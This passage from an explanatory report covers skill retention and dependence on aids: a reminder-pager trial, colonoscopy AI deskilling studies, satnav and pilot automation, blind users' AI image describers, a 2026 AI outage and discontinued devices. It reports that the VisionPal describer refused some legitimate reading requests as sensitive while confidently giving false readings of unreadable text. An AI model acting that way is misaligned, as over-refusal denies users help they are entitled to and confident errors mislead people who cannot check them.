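The chatbot experiments tested people after minutes or weeks of help, mostly with schoolwork. A British trial of a reminder pager tested help much closer to daily functioning. The pager, from a service called NeuroPage, bleeped at set times and showed a short message, for instance about medication or an appointment. Office staff entered the messages, so the user only had to carry the pager and read it. The 143 people in the trial, aged 8 to 83, had trouble with memory, planning, attention or organisation, mostly because of a head injury or a stroke.

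*A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) reports on the 63 participants with a traumatic brain injury. Each person chose which tasks to be reminded about. The researchers randomly assigned some people to get a pager straight away and the others to wait seven weeks. They recorded the share of chosen tasks that people completed in two weeks at the start and in the last two weeks of each seven-week stage.

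| Stage | Pager first | Waiting list first |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone had a pager | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| First seven weeks | 71.8% (with pager) | 49.1% (still waiting) |
| Next seven weeks | 67.2% (pager returned) | 73.6% (with pager) |

People who had returned their pagers kept about four fifths of their improvement. Natural recovery probably doesn't explain this, because the people on the waiting list barely changed in seven weeks. Having a pager still helped somewhat, since people who had one in the last stage completed significantly more tasks than those who had returned theirs. But the researchers stopped counting seven weeks after the first group returned their pagers, so the trial can't show whether the gains lasted a year.

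*Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008), a later analysis of the same trial, covers 36 people who had had a stroke. They also did better with the pager, but as a group they returned to their starting level after giving it up. They were older than the people with traumatic injuries, their injuries were more recent, and they had poorer *executive function*, the ability to plan, begin and switch between tasks. Among the people with traumatic injuries, those with poorer executive function also kept less of their gain. Executive function may therefore matter more than the cause of the injury, but this is a correlation, and something else about these people could explain it.

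The people with strokes did much worse once the pager was gone, so they did depend on it. But they seem to have managed as well without it as they had before they first used one, so the pager had not weakened their original ability, as deskilling would.

### How a reminder can become a routine

Fish, Wilson and Manly (2010), in *The assessment and rehabilitation of prospective memory problems*, write that remembering to do something later requires a person to store the intention, recall it at the right moment, act on it, and then register that it is done. A pager takes over the remembering, but a user reminded to take her tablets still has to stop what she is doing, find them and swallow them.

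Suppose the pager bleeps at nine every morning, just as she finishes breakfast. At first she takes her tablets because of the bleep, but after some weeks of taking them straight after breakfast, clearing the table may be enough to remind her. The review cites an experiment in which people had to make a phone call once a day for five days, and the most effective strategy was to link the call to something they already did routinely. If she has formed a link like this, she can return the pager and still take her tablets. She would find it much harder to remember a dentist's appointment this way, because it happens once and at no particular point in her routine.

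This explanation fits the pager trial's results, although the trial didn't test it. Someone with poor executive function may have trouble moving from one activity to the next, so finishing breakfast might never become a strong enough cue. Fish and colleagues conclude that the pager worked as training for some people, while others would need it long term.

Training the memory directly takes far more effort. One patient in the review at first couldn't carry out a simple instruction, such as raising a hand, after a 60-second delay. After 58 hours of training over four and a half months, the patient could do it after an eight-minute delay between 40% and 80% of the time. That is real progress, but everyday tasks such as keeping a dentist's appointment require remembering for much longer.

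A reminder can be useful without naming the task. The review also describes a study of people with brain injuries who had to phone a voicemail service at four set times a day. On five of the ten days, chosen at random, they received text messages that said only "STOP", which they had been trained to treat as a cue to think about what they had planned. The researchers avoided sending texts close to the time of a call, and people still did much better on days with texts. An AI assistant could give this kind of help to someone who knows her plans but gets absorbed in other things, and she would still do the remembering herself.

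### Five years with a pager

Long use of an aid doesn't guarantee a lasting routine. In *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient*, Fish, Manly and Wilson (2008) describe R.P., a woman with damage to both frontal lobes after a brain haemorrhage. Her memory and general intelligence were in the average range. She knew what she had to do and wanted to do it, but often couldn't get started.

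R.P. used a pager successfully for about five years. She and her husband then replaced it with an electronic organiser she could program herself, partly because they hoped it would make her more independent. She gradually stopped using the organiser, and her problems returned. When the researchers saw her again, she was unreliable about her medication and took an estimated five hours to get ready in the morning. Her test scores had hardly changed in ten years, so her condition had probably not got worse.

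The researchers then tried a paper checklist and a new pager, with periods of no aid in between. Compared with those periods, the pager shortened her morning routine by about an hour and her evening routine by 37 minutes, and she took every dose without her husband prompting her. During a week without the pager, her performance immediately returned to its earlier level. Six months after the study, she still used the pager and enjoyed it.

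R.P.'s husband thought the pager worked because its messages seemed to come from another person. Another likely reason is that the organiser required more of the ability she lacked, since she had to get round to setting the reminders. An AI assistant that waits for its user to open it would have the same drawback, however good its advice. This is only one case, but it is a useful warning about replacing a simple aid with a more flexible one for the sake of independence.

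### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A pager prompts its user to do something, whereas the AI used in colonoscopy does part of the job. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

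Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians.

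This was a before-and-after comparison, although the centres were taking part in a randomised trial. That trial randomised whether the AI was on or off on a given day, not which doctors were exposed to AI. Every "before" colonoscopy took place earlier than every "after" one, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

The centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, with and without AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they only divided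 patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over. For 37% of patients, they didn't know why the colonoscopy had been ordered.

The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. But the figures would look much the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same.

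Even if the drop was real, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas, since people seldom lose a skill in three months after practising it for decades. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI help. If doctors got used to waiting for the software to mark a spot, they might search less actively when it was off, and this habit could disappear quickly.

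Some critics accepted the result but interpreted it differently. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other things, such as getting the whole bowel lining into view. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals make sure doctors can still cope when the AI is missing or wrong. This is reasonable, but Budzyń and colleagues' data can't show whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to these and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field still had to determine whether the effect was genuine.

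### The Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) found no such drop. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors, who each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

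| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was withdrawn, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before AI. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and nearly a year and a half passed on average between their first and third phases, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

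Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. The researchers suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would help someone who gives up an aid for good, but most people who depend on an assistant are more like the Polish doctors, because they use it nearly every day and sometimes have to manage without it when the battery is flat or the service is down.

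Two other studies found no harm. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, discusses a Japanese team's three-year study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after AI arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study took place at a single centre, and some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. The editorial contrasts this result with a drop in detection in a Polish study, "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but all 19 doctors in that study were experienced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study covered only six doctors.

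The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy is weak. It comes mainly from one before-and-after comparison during an unusual winter. The later studies don't support the claim, although they weren't designed well enough to refute it.

### Satellite navigation

Drivers who follow a satnav still control the car and watch the traffic, but they no longer have to know where they are. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers on unaided navigation tasks on a computer. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives tended to have worse spatial memory. This correlation alone is weak evidence that satnav use harms memory, because people who get lost easily have more reason to use a satnav.

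Dahmani and Bohbot also retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used satellite navigation more in between showed a steeper decline. This is better evidence because it follows the same people over time, but with only 13 drivers, two or three unusual ones could have produced the pattern. The heavier users hadn't reported a worse sense of direction, which Dahmani and Bohbot took as a sign that they weren't using satnavs to make up for one. But people can misjudge their own abilities, as the Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot did.

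The results may not apply to blind pedestrians like Anne. A driver could usually have made the same journey with a map, whereas a blind person without GPS might have stayed at home. If an app gets Anne to places she would never have tried otherwise, she may get more practice at finding her way than before, even if she learns less from each trip.

### Flying by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and a jet's autopilot and flight computer can do most of the flying and navigation. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a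 map display and working out the next navigation step.

The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. The mental tasks may also have been harder from the start. In their reply to the letters about colonoscopy, however, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. If pilots lose some precision but can still control the aircraft, this is compatible with the finding that hand skills hold up.

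It makes sense that the mental skills would be more fragile. A pilot who hasn't steered by hand for a month will notice within seconds if the aircraft drifts and can correct it, but nothing alerts a pilot who has stopped keeping track of the aircraft's position, because the map display shows it anyway. Casner and colleagues thought the mental skills might last longer in pilots who stay mentally involved while the automation is flying, for instance by working out the next step before the computer shows it.

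### Prompting an action and doing the thinking

Whether an aid only prompts people or takes over from them depends on which skill they want to keep. A satnav prompts its user, who makes every turn herself, but it chooses the turns for her, and choosing them is the skill at risk. Satellite navigation therefore fits less well than the pager trial with the idea that aids that prompt people preserve their skills and aids that take over destroy them.

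Although the pager reminded people what to do, some of them got better at completing tasks without it. Repetition may explain why the results for pagers and satnavs differ. Someone who gets the same message at the same time each day can learn the pattern, whereas a satnav gives different instructions for every new destination. If so, someone who drives to work with a satnav should eventually learn that route but get little better at finding new places. Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Dahmani and Bohbot tested this, but it would be easy to check.

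An AI assistant could help someone plan her week by reminding her on Sunday evening to make a plan, asking what she has forgotten after she makes one, or producing the whole plan. If she wants to keep the skill, the reminder alone leaves her the most practice. R.P. would probably have needed much more than a weekly reminder, because she had trouble acting on what she already knew. Both people might type "help me plan my week", and an assistant couldn't tell them apart by that request alone.

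### Who could schedule practice at home

Aviation's main remedy is deliberate practice without the automation. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions are suitable. Pilots also train regularly in simulators, where mistakes are harmless. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that pilots should sometimes navigate without the map display too, because practice at steering isn't enough.

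Doctors have proposed something similar. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "deliberate AI-off practice", in real work or in simulation, and to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published with theirs, recommend that trainees have regular sessions without AI.

But the Polish doctors were already getting plenty of practice without AI. The software was off for 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, and the drop appeared in those 648. If the drop was real, switching off the aid every other day was not enough to prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors usually don't find out when they miss an adenoma. Pilots in a simulator have an instructor who tells them what they got wrong, and people practising at home would need similar feedback.

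At home, nobody has the job of arranging practice. An airline pays for its pilots' practice and a regulator checks that they are fit to fly, but someone who uses an assistant for her shopping and travel has no employer or regulator for those tasks. A cane instructor or occupational therapist could set exercises, but their courses end. A relative could arrange practice, though Fish and colleagues note in R.P.'s case report that patients may experience a carer's constant reminders as nagging. Some people manage by themselves, like the guide dog user who practises with her cane while the dog is at the groomer. She has decades of experience and a regular occasion to practise.

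The assistant itself could offer practice, since it is available every day and could track how each attempt went. The company that makes it may not want this. Chalkidis and Søgaard call for AI developers to promote "disengagement" from their products, but they see no apparent economic incentive for companies to do so and therefore argue for regulation. A company might still offer practice if enough users asked for it. Users should choose whether to turn it on, because an assistant that withheld help from everyone on set days would leave people who can't manage without it unsupported.

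The pager trial suggests a simple way to do this. Someone who gets reminders for her tablets, her plants and her bins could agree to turn off the plant reminder for two weeks and keep the others. If she still waters the plants, the reminder can stay off, with another check a few months later. If the plants wilt, she turns it back on. For someone like R.P., a week would probably be long enough to find out, and repeating the test every month would have little point.

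Anne could try the same with a route she already knows. She could walk to the pet shop on a quiet morning with the directions off and the phone in her pocket, and check her location only if she got lost. If she made a wrong turn, the app could show her afterwards where it happened, feedback that the Polish doctors didn't have.

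## Blind people using AI descriptions: errors and outages

Anne can practise her walk to the pet shop, but she depends on an app to read a printed letter, no matter how much she practises. The app can give a wrong answer or no answer. Getting no answer is easier to deal with in one respect, because she always knows when it happens.

### From the photo to the answer

Two of the best-known apps are Microsoft's Seeing AI and Be My Eyes. Be My Eyes began as a way to reach sighted volunteers by video and later added an AI describer called Be My AI. Suppose Anne wants to check a medicine bottle. She takes a photo, and the app sends it, with a written instruction she never sees, over the internet to a language model that accepts pictures. The model returns a short description, and her phone reads it aloud. If she then asks what the dose is, the app resends the photo with the whole conversation so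 far. Camera glasses work in much the same way, but the camera is in the frame and she hears the answer through small speakers near her ears.

Errors can start with the photo. A sighted person would see on the screen that a thumb was covering half the label, but Anne may not know. The app's hidden instruction to its AI model also affects what she hears. Gonzalez Penuela's team built VisionPal, the app for their diary study, to work like Seeing AI. They instructed its model to describe each photo in one sentence and leave out anything obvious to a blind person. One sentence about a medicine bottle could easily omit the expiry date.

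The model can then misread the photo. It produces the words that seem most likely given the picture and the text so far, rather than copying the label letter by letter. This makes little difference when the photo is sharp, but if a digit is smudged, the model may fill in a common dose in a sentence as fluent as a correct one. Older text-recognition software often produced gibberish when it couldn't read something, which warned the listener. An early mistake can also carry over into later answers, because the model processes the earlier conversation again each time it responds.

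### How often the answers were wrong

About 92% of VisionPal's first descriptions contained nothing false, but it did much worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, and VisionPal got 311 fully right. Another 122 answers were partly or wholly false, which is the 22% error rate mentioned earlier. Excluding the 81 questions VisionPal didn't answer, the error rate was 26%.

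Reading was the biggest problem. Of 156 questions about text or graphics, VisionPal answered 64 correctly or at least without a false statement, gave false information on 54 and declined to answer 28. When it read something out, nearly half of its answers contained an error, often a small one such as a wrong cooking time or house number. Reading is also blind people's most common use of these tools. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the American Foundation for the Blind's survey and found that 93% of blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions used them to read text.

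VisionPal also declined questions for the wrong reasons. Most of its refusals were for content it classed as sensitive, but it still answered confidently when text was unreadable. It refused to read one participant's envelope, yet it read out another's entire letter about his salary. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer a plausible reply to "I am unsure". They didn't test this explanation.

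These error rates, including the 22% figure, are out of date because the study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and models have improved a great deal since. The study also covered only 20 people, all experienced with such apps. An object's shape and material may affect accuracy as much as the model does. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an older test of Seeing AI and OrCam, a camera that clips onto glasses, in which the devices read every word of material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

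Better models won't necessarily make people proportionally safer, because people may check the answers less. One participant gradually stopped checking VisionPal's answers after a run of correct ones. Suppose someone checks nine out of ten answers and catches every error in those. If errors become ten times rarer but she stops checking, she will miss about as many as before.

### How blind users check an answer

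Blind users have several ways to check an answer, and each catches different mistakes. For example, people retake photos from another angle or against a different background, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). This should catch errors caused by glare or blur, but a model that can't read an unusual typeface may misread it the same way twice.

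Another option is to ask a second app. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind users questioning an AI about images, did this when accuracy was important. But Seeing AI and Be My AI have both used GPT-4-type models, so they may make the same mistakes. If the two apps disagree, Anne learns that at least one is wrong, but their agreement tells her less than agreement between two people who read the label separately.

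*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) found that blind people used their other senses to catch AI errors, or asked someone sighted. Touch, smell and hearing are useful checks because they don't share the model's weaknesses. For example, a diary participant setting up a printer disputed VisionPal's claim that it had braille markings, which can be checked by touch. Touch can't verify a printed dose. Context sometimes reveals that a label has been misread, but only when the mistake is absurd, as it was for the person told that their ointment label said to chew four tablets.

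Many blind people ask a sighted person to check the AI's output when the stakes are high. One respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey had used AI to read and fill in tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. A person who checked the forms found mistakes that would have caused serious trouble with the filing.

Beginners may not check at all. In *Say It My Way*, one person who had never used such a system trusted it from the start. Another participant trusted its reading of packaging because "the app would not invent information". Language models can invent information, though the assumption was fairly sensible for older scanning software. The experienced diary participant also stopped checking, so long use doesn't guarantee caution. Anne would do better to decide in advance which answers always need a check, such as medicine doses and amounts of money, than to rely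 on how trustworthy the app has seemed lately.

### Why disabled users rated the descriptions higher

Disabled users in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey rated AI descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did. Among disabled users, 59% rated them mostly accurate and 9% extremely accurate, compared with 52% and 7% of nondisabled users. The gap is modest and, with only 164 nondisabled users, barely statistically significant by a rough calculation.

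The worrying explanation is that blind users miss errors that sighted users see. Silverman and colleagues report that experts the foundation consulted before the survey predicted this problem. The diary study also suggests it, because when participants gave low trust ratings, they had typically checked an answer and found it wrong. However, 168 of the 458 disabled users in the survey were sighted, and Hanuschock and Silverman don't give separate accuracy percentages for the blind users.

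Blind users may also be comparing the descriptions with older, worse ones. In an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, an older captioning model described only 32% of photos as a human would. Someone who remembers that software has good reason to be impressed, while a sighted person compares the description with what they can see. About half of the blind and low-vision users in the survey used AI descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users, so they may also have learned through practice to take clearer photos and ask better questions. People who found the descriptions useless had probably stopped using them.

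The pattern was reversed for captions, which 50% of disabled users and 59% of nondisabled users rated mostly accurate. Deaf people can't check captions by ear, but only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing. Most of the group could hear what the captions got wrong, so the result is little evidence against the idea that people overrate what they can't check. Researchers could settle the question by having blind and sighted people rate the same descriptions and comparing both sets of ratings with the actual pictures.

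In the survey, 21% of blind and low-vision users said that a mistake in an AI description had harmed them, compared with 9% of nondisabled users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this is because blind people can't check the descriptions by looking and more often use the tools for medical or financial information. Blind people also use the tools far more often, which gives them more chances to encounter a harmful error. The survey could count only the errors that people eventually discovered.

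### Handing over to a person

If Be My AI's answer isn't good enough, the user can use the same app to call a sighted volunteer who speaks her language. The volunteer sees live video from her phone and talks to her, and the call is free. Aira offers a similar service with trained interpreters, but users pay for it unless an organisation such as an employer or an airport covers the cost.

A person on a video call can tell Anne to turn the bottle to the left and see straight away whether she has. The diary participants wanted the same live guidance from VisionPal, which worked from one photo at a time. One suggested that it first ask what the user wanted to focus on, then guide the camera until the target was centred. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite research in which remote human assistants often asked users for context before they could help.

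The call takes time, because Anne has to wait for someone to answer, explain what she needs and move the phone around. Earlier services such as VizWiz, which sent a photo and a question to volunteers, were slower because replies were often delayed. A remote helper may have an advantage over one who is present when a blind person is finding their way. In a 2008 comparison, blind people kept a better sense of where they were with a remote guide, although guidance in person was faster and produced fewer mistakes.

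A call also means less privacy, because a stranger may see Anne's prescription, her bank balance and the state of her kitchen. About one in six diary entries contained sensitive material such as medical or financial details. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of people who used AI descriptions would rather have AI than a human read them sensitive information if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled users would still prefer AI if the tool shared the images with a technology company.

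Refusals make this worse. If a model refuses to read a private letter, the user has to find a person to read it, even though it may be the kind of document she least wants anyone else to see. The foundation recommends that companies not censor descriptions without the user's consent. An app could warn her that an address is visible and then read it if she wants.

Human help isn't always available either. A video call needs a charged phone, a better connection than a single photo does, and someone who is free to answer. In a quiet waiting room, other patients would hear the conversation. But a call between two people doesn't need a language model, so it can still work when the AI is down.

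### The outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US Pacific time, three major AI services, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok, had trouble at the same time. Walker (2026) reported that day in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to fail together. It was late afternoon in London, when Anne might have been starting to cook.

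Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that kept some people out of ChatGPT from about 7:43 to 8:17, and later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic attributed its failure to an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "compute partners", other companies that use its machines. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* notes that it didn't name them. Grok was down the longest, for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

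No company has confirmed a common cause. A routing error at OpenAI and a failure in Memphis sound like separate faults, though their timing could suggest a connection. This uncertainty is a problem for users who keep a second app as a backup, because they cannot find out whether both apps depend on the same data centre.

Switching between these three services was a poor fallback that morning, but some people may have had other options. Users complained about Google's Gemini too, but *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) notes that Google never reported an official outage. An app that reaches OpenAI's models through its developer interface could also have kept working, since OpenAI's notices that day named ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In another incident, according to OpenAI's write-up, ChatGPT users got errors for about 53 minutes while the developer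 interface was unaffected. About 18% of requests failed at the peak, so trying again would often have worked.

### What an availability figure means for one person

Suppose a service is down for 22.5 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so it is available 99.74% of the time. If someone needs it ten times a day, at random times, about nine of her 3,650 requests that year will fail.

The same calculation can be made from the companies' own records. OpenAI reported 99.91% availability for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026. Reported availability for claude.ai, where people chat with Claude, rose from 98.82% over the 90 days to 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) to 99.36% over the 90 days to 26 August (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows how much downtime each rate would mean if it lasted a whole year.

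| Service and period | Availability | Hours down per year | Failures per year at ten uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 99.74% | 22.5 | 9 |
| ChatGPT, December to March | 99.91% | 8 | 3 |
| claude.ai, 90 days to 26 August | 99.36% | 56 | 23 |
| claude.ai, 90 days to 10 June | 98.82% | 103 | 43 |

With uptimes of 99.91% and 99.36%, ChatGPT and claude.ai would be down together for about three minutes a year if they failed independently. On the morning of 3 September, their problems overlapped for about 34 minutes, more than this calculation would predict for a decade. A user who estimates a second app's value by multiplying the two failure rates will overestimate it if the apps can fail for the same reason.

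An average also doesn't show when the failures happen. Nine failures could be spread out, each over in minutes, or could all fall on one day when nothing Anne tries works. The incident log that Anthropic (2026) kept for early November shows how failures can cluster. From 3 to 11 November, it listed only two problems with Claude, lasting 14 minutes and four minutes. On 13 November, users had trouble logging in, and a few hours later claude.ai and several related services faltered. Scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late, and some didn't run at all. Someone who relied on a scheduled task to remind her to take her tablets could have missed a dose without noticing any outage.

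On 16 November, Claude had problems from 7:32 to 8:45 in the morning, London time, which was around midnight in California. An incident on 24 August had also covered breakfast time in Britain, from 5:50 to 8:36. When a company does risky maintenance at night in its home country, a blind person elsewhere may be using the assistant to sort her pills.

The availability figure can also hide which function failed. On 23 July, a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's suppliers caused errors for some users between 7:44 a.m. and 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. According to OpenAI (2026), the affected features included attachments and the checks it runs on images. A person who types questions might have noticed little, but one who needs to send a photo could have lost the whole service. OpenAI warns that its availability figures combine all subscription levels, models and types of error, and that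 a customer's experience may differ.

A provider's figure also doesn't cover everything between the user and the model. In the diary study, 18 of the 549 answerable questions (3.3%) got no response because the connection to the model failed or timed out. At that rate, someone who asked ten questions a day would have about 120 failures a year. The study's small research app from 2024 may have been less reliable than a commercial one, but users of commercial apps also have flat batteries and weak signals, which no company's status page records.

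Wrong answers are still likely to be a bigger problem than outages. At the diary study's error rate, someone who asked ten follow-up questions a day would get about 800 partly or wholly false answers a year. Even if newer models have cut that rate by 90%, she would get about 80, compared with nine outages in the worked example. She would notice every outage that stopped her from getting an answer, but she might not notice most of the errors.

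### Ways to make failure less harmful

The simplest remedy for wrong answers is to have the assistant flag uncertain ones. One diary participant wanted VisionPal to introduce a guess with "I can't be too sure". This works only if the flagged answers are the ones likely to be wrong, and VisionPal gave confident answers about text it couldn't read. A warning on every answer would be no better, because Anne would soon stop listening to it. A specific warning would help her more, for instance that the second digit is blurred and she should turn the bottle slightly. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), participants often responded to the answer "Don't know" by rotating the object.

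An app could also compare several AI descriptions of the same image, without asking the model how sure it is. *Surfacing Variations* proposes showing users where the descriptions differ, and *Say It My Way* suggests that apps run extra checks in the background. If one model reads 100 mg and another reads 200 mg, Anne knows to call the pharmacist. The method will miss mistakes that all the models make. It also takes longer and costs more, so it makes more sense for a medicine label than for the colour of a shirt.

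An offline model, which runs on the phone, would keep working through an outage like the one in September. It would also keep photos on the phone, which should satisfy many of the people who don't want to share images with a technology company. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers offer such models and let users switch easily between the phone and the company's servers. But a model small enough for a phone is usually less capable than one on a server. If the app switched models without telling Anne, she would get extra errors that she couldn't detect, whereas she could at least notice an outage. The app should announce the switch aloud and perhaps stop reading doses until the main service returns.

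Stored routines, such as the raised dot on Anne's oven or a rubber band around one of two similar medicine bottles, work without a model. An app could also save an answer that a pharmacist has confirmed, so that Anne doesn't have to ask a model the same question every morning. This would protect her from errors as well as outages. But a saved answer goes out of date when the doctor changes the dose, and a stored routine can't help her read a letter that arrived today.

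Anne needs a named contact for new post, like those listed in care backup plans, who can read her letters when the app is down and check the app's reading when it is working. She can choose someone she trusts with her bank statements, whereas she can't choose which volunteer answers her call. But her neighbour goes on holiday, sleeps at night and may get tired of being asked. Two contacts would be safer than one, with the volunteer service as a third option for anything that isn't private. An assistant could suggest the contact at the right moment. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues want AI describers to make this kind of handover and to say plainly when they can't answer a question.

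AI descriptions can also serve as a fallback for other aids. Eight of the 20 diary participants used VisionPal to describe their computer screen when their screen reader, the program that reads on-screen text aloud, failed. An AI outage could leave them without that backup, and they might not find out until both were down.

A rehearsal would reveal problems like this before they matter. Anne could put her phone in flight mode one quiet afternoon and try to cook dinner and deal with the post, to test her other arrangements. She might discover that her neighbour's number is stored only in the phone, or that the offline text reader needs a download she never made.

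To check for wrong answers, which flight mode won't reveal, she could keep ten letters that the app has read to her and ask her neighbour to read them again. Ten letters are too few to measure an error rate, but if the app got the amount on a gas bill wrong, she would know to have someone check the next one.

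## Discontinued aids: the Argus II implant, Soundscape and Moxie

Anne's afternoon in flight mode prepares her for an outage, which normally ends within hours. If the company closed her app for good, she would need a replacement, and whether she could get one would depend largely on what the company had done beforehand. The makers of the Argus II retinal implant, the Soundscape navigation app and the Moxie talking robot each withdrew an aid that people relied on. People with the implant could do almost nothing about the withdrawal. Soundscape's users could switch to replacements once other people had built them, and Moxie's owners could try to run the robot at home. Only Moxie used a language model, but people relied on all three companies much as Anne relies on hers.

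### An implant whose maker stopped answering the phone

The Argus II gave a crude form of vision to people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the eye. A small camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processing unit on the user's belt. The unit reduced the video to a pattern of 60 black-and-white pixels and sent the pattern back to the glasses, which transmitted it to the implant. The implant's 60 electrodes stimulated the retina several times a second, and the user saw flashes of light. Some people could make out the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing, while others struggled to see basic shapes.

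Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris investigated the Argus II and its Californian maker, Second Sight, for *IEEE Spectrum*, in an article that StatNano (2022) republished. The device cost about $150,000 in the United States, roughly five times as much as comparable implants. One patient estimated the total cost, including surgery and months of training, at $497,000, and insurers typically paid most of it. Second Sight still lost money on the product. By 2024, 388 people had received the implant, according to *Visual Prosthetic Development and Implantee Needs* (2024).

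On 18 July 2019, Second Sight wrote to users that it was phasing out the Argus II to concentrate on Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain directly. The company promised to keep a full team of support and rehabilitation staff and said it had secured future supplies. A former engineer told Strickland and Harris that the company did little for the device after that. On 30 March 2020, Second Sight laid off most of its remaining staff and announced that it intended to wind down, saying the pandemic had made it harder to raise money. Within weeks, most of its equipment was up for auction.

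Second Sight didn't tell its users. One of them, Ross Doerr, was expecting a software upgrade when he heard rumours and called his rehabilitation therapist. She had just lost her job and told him the upgrade wasn't coming. He had also developed severe vertigo, and his doctor ordered an MRI to rule out a brain tumour. An MRI scanner's magnetic field can interact with the implant, so clinics had instructions to contact the company before scanning anyone who had one, but nobody there answered. Doerr had a different kind of scan, which found nothing but left him unsure whether he had a tumour. His dentist was afraid even to X-ray him, as he explains in Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022).

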